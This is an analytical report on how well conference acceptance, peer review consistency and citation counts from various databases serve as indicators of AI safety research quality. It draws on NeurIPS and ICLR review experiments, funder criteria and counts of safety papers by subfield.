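# Publication venues and citation counts as evidence of AI safety research quality

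## Where AI safety research appears and what its quality could mean

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act on aims nobody intended. The part of the field concerned with unintended aims is called alignment. Researchers publish some of this work in peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings, and much more on preprint servers, company websites and an internet forum. People deciding which work deserves funding or attention rarely have time to read it closely, and many lack the training. They rely instead on indicators, which are countable stand-ins for research quality, chiefly how many papers the leading conferences have accepted and how often other papers cite them.

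### Who produces the research

Most AI safety research comes from the companies that build the largest models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the model-testing group METR, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and government bodies, especially the UK AI Security Institute. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 70 technical safety organisations, with about 620 full-time staff at those still active. The UK institute is the largest listed, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR 31 and Google DeepMind 30, while most of the university groups have ten or fewer.

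These figures are rough. The compiler found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff from their websites, and one nonprofit, Apart Research, appears in the table twice. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that the survey measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many people who do the same work under another name. Any comparison of output per organisation depends on which organisations and papers are included. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares only five companies and six universities, yet uses 1,178 papers on safety and dependable operation, selected from 9,439 on generative AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) takes papers from a list that includes Meta, Google Research, small nonprofits, the UK institute and,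 oddly, the ML Safety papers of a conference.

### How the field came to publish where it does

The oldest organisation in the 2025 survey is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that became known for mathematical work on idealised agents. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, was an early university centre for the subject, but for years most of the discussion took place elsewhere. MIRI built and maintained the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for highly technical discussion that opened around 2015.

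The Alignment Forum replaced that site in 2018. According to the EA Forum's entry on it, the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, opened a test version on 10 July and launched the finished forum on 29 October. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the team explained that the old site had been awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter, and that researchers also needed somewhere semi-private to talk. The new forum was to cover more than agent foundations, which the team regarded as one approach to alignment among others. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, named an easier start for new researchers as a core goal. The developers reasoned that a young field might once have founded a journal or a conference, but that a forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. It began with 50 to 100 members.

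By 2022 the Alignment Forum held a large part of the literature. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 707 arXiv papers. Forum posts are usually shorter than papers, so these counts exaggerate the forum's share of the work, but a search limited to formal publications would still have missed a lot. Since then, the number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences has grown from a few dozen a year to many hundreds.

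*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) uses a table of 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026 to trace how research directions appeared, merged and faded. It rejects as too tidy the account that language models turned a philosophers' worry into an engineering discipline. Money and research attention rarely moved together, and one tended to trail the other by years, so the number of papers in a direction is a poor guide to how much funding it has at the time.

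### What each outlet filters

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting submissions in 2026, went through the existing outlets one by one to argue that the field needed a new one. Their interest in finding fault is a reason to discount their complaints somewhat, but they are specific about how each outlet filters research.

At a traditional journal, an editor sends the manuscript to specialists, who may ask for several rounds of changes. This can be thorough, but it is slow and costly, and the founders add that reviewers in mathematics or philosophy often do not know the alignment literature or why its problems matter. Machine learning relies instead on conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit by a shared deadline, and the organisers can recruit reviewers from among them, which speeds up the process. The founders think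 this also makes reviewing rushed and weakly motivated, and that the conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. Workshops, the smaller meetings that often accompany a conference, are less selective. A workshop paper usually does not count as the final version, so its authors can revise it and submit it to a conference later.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, usually on arXiv, an open repository. Reports on an organisation's website go through whatever internal checks the organisation chooses to run. The Alignment Forum screens members more than posts. Members join by invitation, post freely and can bring over other people's posts from LessWrong, and readers' votes help decide which posts get noticed. The journal's founders concede that a few posts attract intense expert scrutiny, but say that deep review is often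 missing outside the most popular ones.

The same work may start as a forum post, become a preprint, appear at a workshop and end up in conference proceedings. The Alignment Journal requires manuscripts to be on a preprint server before submission. Reviewers may therefore have rejected a paper listed as a preprint, still be reading it or never have seen it.

### Foundational and applied work

Foundational work is conceptual or mathematical research on agency, reasoning, learning or alignment that does not depend on a particular current model, such as a proof about when an agent would want to rewrite its own decision procedure. Applied work builds, tests or studies existing machine learning systems, for example by measuring how often a certain kind of manipulation works on a chatbot.

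According to its scope statement, a submission to the new Alignment Journal should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems and impossibility results qualify, as do conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with reports of findings from inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They welcome experiments that test a general claim and rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. The editors therefore select papers by the kind of claim they make, and a mostly experimental paper can count as foundational.

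Few people are employed to do foundational work. In the 2025 survey, the active organisations labelled "agent foundations" have a combined eight of the 620 full-time staff.

### Four meanings of quality

Calling a paper good can mean that it is correct, with proofs that hold, experiments that replicate, and caveats that readers will see. It can mean that the paper offers insight, teaching readers something new about intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score does not by itself count as insight, a point that is explicit in the Alignment Journal's criteria. It can also mean that the paper is relevant to reducing risk, so that the world would be safer if people acted on the result. Or it can refer to uptake, where other researchers cite the paper and build on it, or a company changes its practice because of it.

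The journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value, and it defines "value" narrowly. A paper meets this criterion if some alignment researchers, however few, currently have nothing better to read. Judging this means predicting whether colleagues will use the paper, which is closer to measuring uptake than risk reduction. The narrow definition is understandable because reviewers can check a proof and say whether they learned something, but nobody can score a paper against the catastrophes that safety research is meant to prevent, since they have not happened.

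A paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson from the 2025 alignment conference ODYSSEY shows that the same work can rate differently on these meanings of quality. Dunbar and Aaronson asked when a very wide neural network with random settings behaves like a random function, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They proved that this happens exactly when the activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. In an assessment that the Alignment Journal reprinted, an anonymous reviewer called the result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results". The theorem therefore does well on correctness but only modestly on new mathematical insight.

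The paper's relevance depends on a conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson used the theorem to propose. It says that if a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random one, such as never producing an all-negative output for any input, then its structure contains a concise explanation of why. If the conjecture is true, it gives a concrete target to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their inner workings. A reader who cares about risk might therefore rate the paper much higher than a reader who cares about difficult proofs would. When the reviewer wrote, nobody could have known how much other researchers would use the paper.

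### Validity and reliability

Validity is how closely an indicator tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated. Citation counts are reliable in the narrow sense that two people who look up a paper in the same database on the same day will get the same number, even if that number is a poor guide to whether the paper is correct. Two experts who read the paper closely are assessing its quality directly, but they may still disagree.

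An indicator can also seem valid because it predicts another indicator. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, has analysed which features of an application predict whether a fellow goes on to publish. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the score for an applicant's existing publication record contributed most to the predictions in the two most recent cohorts examined. The predictions were moderately good. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model ranked the one who published higher about three times in four, though the analysts tested it on the same small groups they had fitted it to, which inflates this figure. They called the finding about publication records unsurprising, since the score measures the same sort of thing as the outcome, and described publication as a narrow outcome. The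 analysis did not address whether past or later papers predict insight or lower risk.

The same data show how much timing matters. In one recent cohort, 12 of 87 fellows had published after about six months, while in an earlier cohort, 26 of 42 had published after about two years.

### Papers, people and organisations

An indicator that is nearly useless for judging a single paper may be somewhat informative about two hundred, because luck in the choice of reviewers tends to even out over many submissions. But a larger sample doesn't correct systematic bias. If reviewers undervalue a certain type of work, or the researchers who do it seldom submit to conferences, adding more papers of that type only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

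On its website, for example, MATS advertises more than 215 research publications, over 17,000 citations and "an organizational h-index of 59", which means that 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each. An earlier recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, listed 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. Citations more than doubled while the number of papers rose by less than half, so a good part of the increase probably came from older papers, whose contents had not changed. The same paper can also count towards a mentor's employer, because MATS fellows write papers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

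These indicators matter to individuals when they try to enter the field. MATS tells applicants that its mentors look for evidence of research ability, which can include publications, blog posts and open-source projects. Funders look for similar evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and reasoning, which closed in February 2026, lists "a relevant publication record or academic background" as one sign that a team is likely to succeed, along with technical experience, a record of popular products and practice in forecasting. It also encourages people without academic credentials to apply. Coefficient Giving's criteria matter because of the size of its funding. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Smaller funders may not have the staff to assess everyone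 who might apply. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by experts because its evaluation capacity is limited.

MATS itself chooses mentors using advisers' ratings rather than citation counts. For its winter 2024–25 programme, as Filan and Kidd describe in *MATS mentor selection*, 87 people applied and a panel of 12 advisers rated them, with a median of four ratings per applicant. MATS accepted those who averaged 7 out of 10 or more, and some with lower scores to keep the range of research wide. One commenter complained that outsiders could not audit the process because the judges were anonymous, and MATS later published some of the names. Anyone can look up citation counts, which is a large part of their appeal to critics who want to compare organisations from outside.

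Early-career researchers feel the pressure to publish most directly. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 68% of surveyed alumni had published alignment work during or after the programme, and that LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. Formal venues are still the standard, however. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they assessed could publish a paper at a top conference within a year, and scholars listed publication record and funding as the main remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety.

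## What acceptance at a machine learning conference shows

At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, a few anonymous reviewers assess each paper, and more senior researchers weigh the reviews to decide whether to accept it. How much acceptance shows about a paper's quality depends on what these people look at and how often others in their place would have made the same decision.

### From submission to decision

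The conferences review papers in broadly the same sequence, which the current NeurIPS handbook (2026) sets out in detail. Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility. They also say what type of contribution it makes, such as theory or a negative result, so that reviewers can adjust their expectations. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers assign papers using these bids and matching software. Conflict-of-interest rules bar reviewers from handling papers by their recent co-authors or by people at institutions where the reviewers have recently worked.

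Each paper usually gets at least three reviews. A reviewer describes its strengths and weaknesses, rates it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors then reply, and NeurIPS (2026) gave them from 27 July to 3 August to do so. They can report new results but cannot submit a revised paper, whereas ICLR lets authors update the manuscript during review. The reviewers discuss the reply, first with the authors and then without them, and may change their scores. The area chair then recommends a decision, and a senior area chair checks that area chairs apply similar standards. The programme chairs, who run the selection, settle the difficult cases.

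A paper's average review score influences whether it is accepted but does not determine it. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully. Other area chairs found serious faults that reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected those papers despite their high ratings.

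### What reviewers check

NeurIPS reviewers judge a paper's quality (whether it is technically sound and supports its claims), significance (including whether other people are likely to use its ideas) and originality (whether it offers new insight). They have no separate score for whether the work would make a catastrophe less likely. A reviewer who cares about that can treat it as part of significance, but another can give the same paper top marks without considering it. Reviewers also comment on whether a paper addresses possible harm to society, and they can refer it to an ethics committee, but these checks mostly concern harm that the research itself might cause.

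Reviewers also check correctness less thoroughly than an outsider might expect. Authors submit code and data as supplementary material, which reviewers may ignore. NeurIPS does not require anyone to run the code, and it advises those who do to use an isolated environment because nobody has vetted it. Proofs and experimental details often go into the appendices. Reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the descriptions of the lowest three levels all allow for mathematics that the reviewer did not check carefully. A reviewer can therefore be "fairly confident" about a theorem without having followed the proof. This is a particular problem for foundational work, which has few suitable reviewers.

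Reviewers have little incentive to put more work into their reviews. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that conferences open a track for refutations, points out that reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks at most. The best reviewers can win free registration. Conferences can reject the papers of reviewers who neglect their duties, but they seldom do. NeurIPS used this penalty in 11 cases in 2025.

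### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how often a different set of reviewers would reach the same decision. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives this as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%.

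The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after the conference had grown more than fivefold. They again duplicated a tenth of the submissions, but drew a new pair of committees for each paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Submitting authors knew they had two sets of reviews to answer, but reviewers did not know that a second copy existed.

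| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Average acceptance rate of the two committees | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same share if committees chose at random | 73.8% | 77.3% |

A disagreement rate of 23% is consistent with the finding that half of the accepted papers would change, because most submissions are papers that both committees reject. Each disagreement is a paper that one committee accepted and the other rejected, and on average half of these papers are on each committee's accepted list. Dividing half the disagreement rate by the acceptance rate therefore gives the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. This share was about 51% in 2021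 (11.5% divided by 22.7%) and about 49% in 2014 (12.95% divided by 26.2%).

These estimates are uncertain. Few accepted papers took part in 2014, so Cortes and Lawrence estimate only that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 62% of accepted papers. For 50 papers in 2021, authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score, which may have made the committees look less consistent than they were. On the other hand, the 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn after authors saw the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate would be 26.6%, but the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would stay the same.

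Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, respondents considered the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their committee's original decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed.

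Honours within the conference are even less reliable. NeurIPS labels a small share of accepted papers "spotlights" or "orals", and organisations like to mention these labels. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers as spotlights or orals and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

### The case for acceptance as a signal

Acceptance provides information even about a single paper. In the 2021 experiment, a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Under random selection, both chances would have been about 23%.

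Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulate a conference whose reviewers agree about as often as those in the experiments did. It accepts 98% of the best 0.5% of papers, 74% of those ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 51% of those between the top 10% and the top 25%. It accepts only 5% of papers from the bottom half, but that half is so large that about one accepted paper in ten still comes from it. "Best" here means best by the judgement reviewers share, so a fashion they all follow would count as quality.

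Acceptance also means that outsiders have read the work. AI safety organisations often share funders, staff and online forums, and a researcher's closest readers may be friends. At a conference, at least three people read an anonymous version, and the conflict rules exclude the authors' colleagues and recent collaborators. If a paper repeats a known result, lacks an obvious comparison or is too muddled to follow, there is a fair chance that one of them will notice. Authors who expect this scrutiny also have a reason to run the missing comparison before they submit. Anonymity is imperfect because NeurIPS lets authors post the paper publicly under their names, though it forbids reviewers to search for the public version.

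ICLR's organisers add that non-experts and institutions need some sign of credibility, because the influence of research is often visible only years later. *Rejoinder* (2026), a contribution to a statistical debate about reviewing, treats scores as noisy measurements of a paper's quality and finds "no compelling reason" to give up formal peer review. A noisy measurement can still be useful to someone who has no better one. *Position* reports that its authors know of no more reliable way to vet so many papers so quickly.

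A careful funder can also learn more from the review process than whether a paper was accepted. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion for every accepted paper, and ICLR also publishes them for rejected papers, with the authors' names. Three reviews take much less time to read than the paper, and they show whether the reviewers admired the work and whether they checked the proof at all.

### Review scores and later citations

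Two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. Cortes and Lawrence, who give this example, needed an outside measure of quality to check whether reviewers were picking the right papers. They used the number of citations each paper had after seven years.

Cortes and Lawrence first adjusted the scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. About half of the remaining variation came from individual reviewers' opinions, and the other half from judgments that reviewers shared. Among the 414 accepted papers, the adjusted scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at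 predicting which good ones would become influential. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted papers.

Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation with later citations harder to find. The 2014 reviewers were also told that a technically strong paper might generate little further work, and they rated potential impact separately. That rating had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to build on. The near-zero result therefore shows that scores were of little use for predicting citations among accepted papers, but it does not show that reviewers failed at what they were asked to judge.

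### An organisation with two papers and one with forty

Suppose that a small organisation submits about nine papers to NeurIPS and has two accepted, which is the average rate. If each paper has the average chance from the 2021 experiment, a second set of committees would reject both of those papers about a quarter of the time, though they might accept some of the other seven instead. The organisation's new total would be one or none in about a third of reruns, and four or more in about a tenth. If a similar organisation has one paper or three, the difference between the two organisations is therefore mostly luck.

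For the large organisation, the second committees would reject about half of the forty accepted papers but accept about twenty that the first committees had turned down. The new total would usually fall between 30 and 50. An outsider can therefore be fairly sure that the organisation produces many papers of conference standard, without being sure about any particular paper. These figures assume that decisions on different papers are independent, which is only roughly true if an organisation's papers share authors and methods.

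The total is still hard to interpret without the number of submissions. In this example, forty accepted papers reflect only an average acceptance rate and many submissions. Rejected papers can also be submitted elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues, including leading ones. A paper with a 15% chance at each conference has nearly a 50% chance of getting into at least one of four. Authors who keep submitting will therefore have longer publication lists than equally good authors who give up after one rejection or never submit.

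An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. The organisers of ICLR (2026) report a rate of 27.4%, which is 5,355 accepted papers out of 19,525 valid submissions. But many authors withdrew their papers before a decision, and the organisers rejected some papers on procedural grounds. ICLR accepted 39% of the remaining papers.

Acceptance rates differ between topics, and these differences do not average out as an organisation submits more papers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic. ICLR accepted 46% of papers on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, but only 18% of those on recognition. Differences in paper quality could explain some of this gap, but topic also helped to predict acceptance among papers with the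 same average score. Among papers that scored about 5.0 in 2026, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. Xu and colleagues cannot tell whether area chairs were correcting for strict reviewers or favouring certain topics. In either case, differences in acceptance rates between an organisation that works on interpretability and one that works on learning theory partly reflect differences between their reviewers.

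### The safety papers that get in

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Serena Oduro, November 2026) is the most detailed count of safety research at these conferences. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, so safety would have had about 100 papers in 2025 if its share had stayed at the 2020 level.

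The study was meant to show that safety research neglects harm to Black communities, and its definition of safety is deliberately narrow. It covers work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. It excludes general work on the robustness of narrow models and most papers on social bias. The definition makes a large difference. Roytburg and Miller used a broader one in an earlier classification. Of the 1,882 papers they labelled as safety that also appear in Silva's data, Silva's method classed only 27% as safety.

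In the first stage, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second, another DeepSeek model rated how central safety was to each paper and dropped those where it was a side issue, which left 2,182. To test the labels, Silva ran a different company's model on samples of the same papers. The two agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics candidates in the first stage. They agreed on 85% about whether the concern was central enough to count, but agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.46, where 1 is perfect. One of the human authors reviewed 34 of these disagreements about centrality and sided with the original model in 29. The yearly totals are therefore approximate, but labeling errors like these could hardly produce a 38-fold rise.

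Growth was concentrated in a few subfields. The model assigned each safety paper to one main subfield:

| Subfield | What the work does | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explains models by their inner workings | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attacks models to find failures | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Trains models to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
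| Adversarial robustness | Makes models resist hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Builds filters and other barriers to misuse | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervises work that people cannot easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Measures harmful or unreliable outputs | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Studies agency and reasoning mathematically | 37 | 1.7% |
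| Scheming and deception | Studies models that mislead people | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities that could cause great harm | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limits what an untrusted model can do | 2 | 0.1% |
| All others | | 82 | 3.8% |

The smallest figures are probably too low. A paper about controlling an untrusted model might count as monitoring, which has its own category, and the study left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Still, these conferences have accepted very few papers on dangerous-capability evaluations from anyone, so a short list of conference papers would be weak evidence against an organisation that specialises in them.

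Silva also reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and describes the subfield as having almost disappeared. Those percentages correspond to about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the share fell because the conferences accepted many more safety papers on other topics.

The safety papers use similar methods. About 94% use automated metrics, which are scores a program can compute, such as the share of attacks that succeed. In AI ethics, the figure is 69%. About 38% of the safety papers examine the inside of a model and 21% design attacks. Only 1.1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in use and 0.4% audit a system. These categories overlap, so some of the papers that use automated metrics also contain other evidence.

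Conferences may favor work that reports scores, but a collection of accepted papers cannot establish this because it doesn't show what reviewers rejected. Researchers who interview users or study deployed systems may prefer to publish elsewhere. However, NeurIPS warns area chairs in its handbook that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and reminds them that not every paper needs extensive experiments.

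### More papers and AI-written reviews

NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and, by Arbuzov and colleagues' account, 30,709 in 2026. Reviewing the 2026 submissions would take about 184,000 hours, assuming, as they do, that a proper review takes two hours. At least up to 2025, the load on each reviewer changed less than the number of submissions because the number of reviewers also grew. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers in 2014 and 20,518 in 2025, with slightly more than one submission per reviewer in both years.

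The organisers worry more about who the reviewers are. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs had to appoint more first-time area chairs, and found that even experienced reviewers struggled with topics whose expert communities were still forming. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions came from teams with nobody on the reviewing committee. When such papers went to full review, ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of papers by committee members.

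For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author and set a stricter limit for newcomers, who may submit only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues that assumes the newest authors are as able as everyone else, those authors lead 76% of the papers that the second rule blocks. The rule could make it harder for people who enter AI safety from outside academia without an established co-author to build the publication record that employers look for, whatever the quality of their work.

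Language models have made it easier to produce both papers and reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written more than 20% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. This estimate is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's detector with a new one on the reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-written, and the new one only 5%. The two detectors were closer on the share that people had written without noticeable help from AI, at 44% and 34% respectively. Reviewers therefore probably used AI for more than half of the reviews, but nobody knows how often it replaced their judgement.

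ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. They did not discard these automatically, because a reviewer may use AI to polish a sound opinion. A more serious problem came later, when someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers returned the scores to what they had been before authors replied to reviews, and gave every paper a new area chair. They found that acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

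ICML had two reviewing policies in 2026, one that banned the use of language models and one that permitted it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 of these reviewers' own submissions, about 2% of all submissions. An organisation could therefore have had a paper rejected because one of its authors broke the reviewing rules, regardless of the quality of the research.

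Nobody has measured how these changes have affected the reliability of decisions. The conference grew fivefold between 2014 and 2021 with no visible loss of consistency, which is some evidence that growth alone does not make decisions less reliable. But the 2014 and 2021 experiments took place before reviewers had capable language models and before submissions more than tripled again. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. This experiment can show how such help changes individual reviews. Testing whether two committees still agree on only half of the papers they accept would require sending the same papers to both again.

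## What citation counts measure, and what happens when researchers aim at them

A citation is an entry in one document's reference list that points to another document. There is no official tally. The totals that organisations advertise come from databases, which collect documents, extract their reference lists and match each reference to the work it names. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex do this differently, and for some well-known AI papers, one database's total is many times another's.

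### Why the databases disagree

A database can count a citation only if it includes the citing document. Google Scholar collects material from across the web, including theses, reports and drafts, while the older commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, concentrate on selected journals and proceedings. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020) compared six databases on about 3.07 million citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006. Google Scholar had 88% of these citations. Microsoft Academic, which has since closed, was second with 60%. In an earlier study, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues found that between 48% and 65% of the citations held only by Google Scholar, depending on the subject area, came from theses, books, conference papers and other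 sources outside journals. This wide coverage is partly an advantage in machine learning, where conference papers are the main literature, but it also means that a passing mention in a student's thesis counts as much as a citation in a paper that extends the work.

Multiple versions of a paper cause larger errors, because other researchers may cite the preprint, the workshop paper or the conference version. Google Scholar groups the versions of a work and adds up their citations, according to its *Publisher Support* page. A database that fails to group them splits the total between separate records. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models, which has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex.

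Separate records of the same paper can also make an organisation look more productive than it is. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that 14% of the entries for company papers downloaded from OpenAlex were duplicates. *MasterSet* (2026) checked Semantic Scholar against the official proceedings of four large conferences and found errors in every conference and year. Some entries were second copies of a preprint, some were workshop papers filed under the main conference, and a few were entire volumes of proceedings listed as papers. Many papers from 2024 and 2025 were missing because Semantic Scholar had not yet processed them, a delay that hurts young organisations most.

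OpenAlex also loses references. Borrego and Urbano (2025) report in *OpenAlex* that the database stores a reference only if it also holds the cited document, whereas Web of Science and Scopus keep a secondary entry for the missing document. In one article they examined, OpenAlex had kept five of nine references. It had lost three government documents and a well-known book, even though it held the book. Borrego and Urbano also describe a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications, for which OpenAlex had 586 million references and Web of Science and Scopus had about 725 million each.

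Reports that exist only on a company's website may not appear in citation databases. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own sites. A citation count based on OpenAlex alone would omit Anthropic, one of the largest producers of safety research.

Forum posts are in a similar position. Google Scholar accepts websites that "consist primarily of scholarly articles", and a discussion forum does not obviously qualify. In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a LessWrong user complained that the two sites offered no simple way to cite a post in an academic paper. The writer of gwern.net replied that a few hidden tags giving the title, author and date had been enough to get that site into Google Scholar. Google Scholar has also occasionally listed Effective Altruism Forum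 posts, but under the wrong titles. Because coverage is haphazard, a post may have no record to which a database could attach citations, and a paper may get no credit when a post builds on it.

These problems matter less for ranking papers within a subject. Martín-Martín and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between Google Scholar's counts and those of the commercial databases, so a paper with many citations in one usually has many in the others. Comparisons between organisations are less reliable because the errors affect some much more than others. Cottier and colleagues matched 42,255 company papers in October 2023 and found that Semantic Scholar's counts were on average 1.9 times as high as OpenAlex's (median 1.4). The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, but only 1.4 for Xerox. OpenAlex also hadn't attributed many of OpenAI's papers to the company. Adding 82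 missing works raised OpenAI's citations from about 13,000 to 20,000. It also roughly doubled the number of known authors, so yearly citations per author fell from 163 to 96.

Citation counts may vary even within a single database. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, warns that Google Scholar's counts change over time and from one query to the next. The study's totals therefore apply only to a snapshot taken in May 2026.

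### The h-index and fractional counting

Analysts usually condense the counts further. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, which combines the number of papers with the citations to each. To calculate it, put the papers in order from most to least cited and call the citations of the *k*th paper c_k. Then

h = the largest k for which c_k ≥ k.

If a researcher's five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 2 citations, h is 4, because the fourth paper has at least four citations and the fifth has fewer than five. If the top paper had 5,000 citations, h would still be 4. This was part of h's appeal to Hirsch, who argued in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* that a few highly cited papers can inflate a citation total, especially when the researcher was one of many co-authors. The total also gives a lot of weight to review articles, which summarise other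 people's findings.

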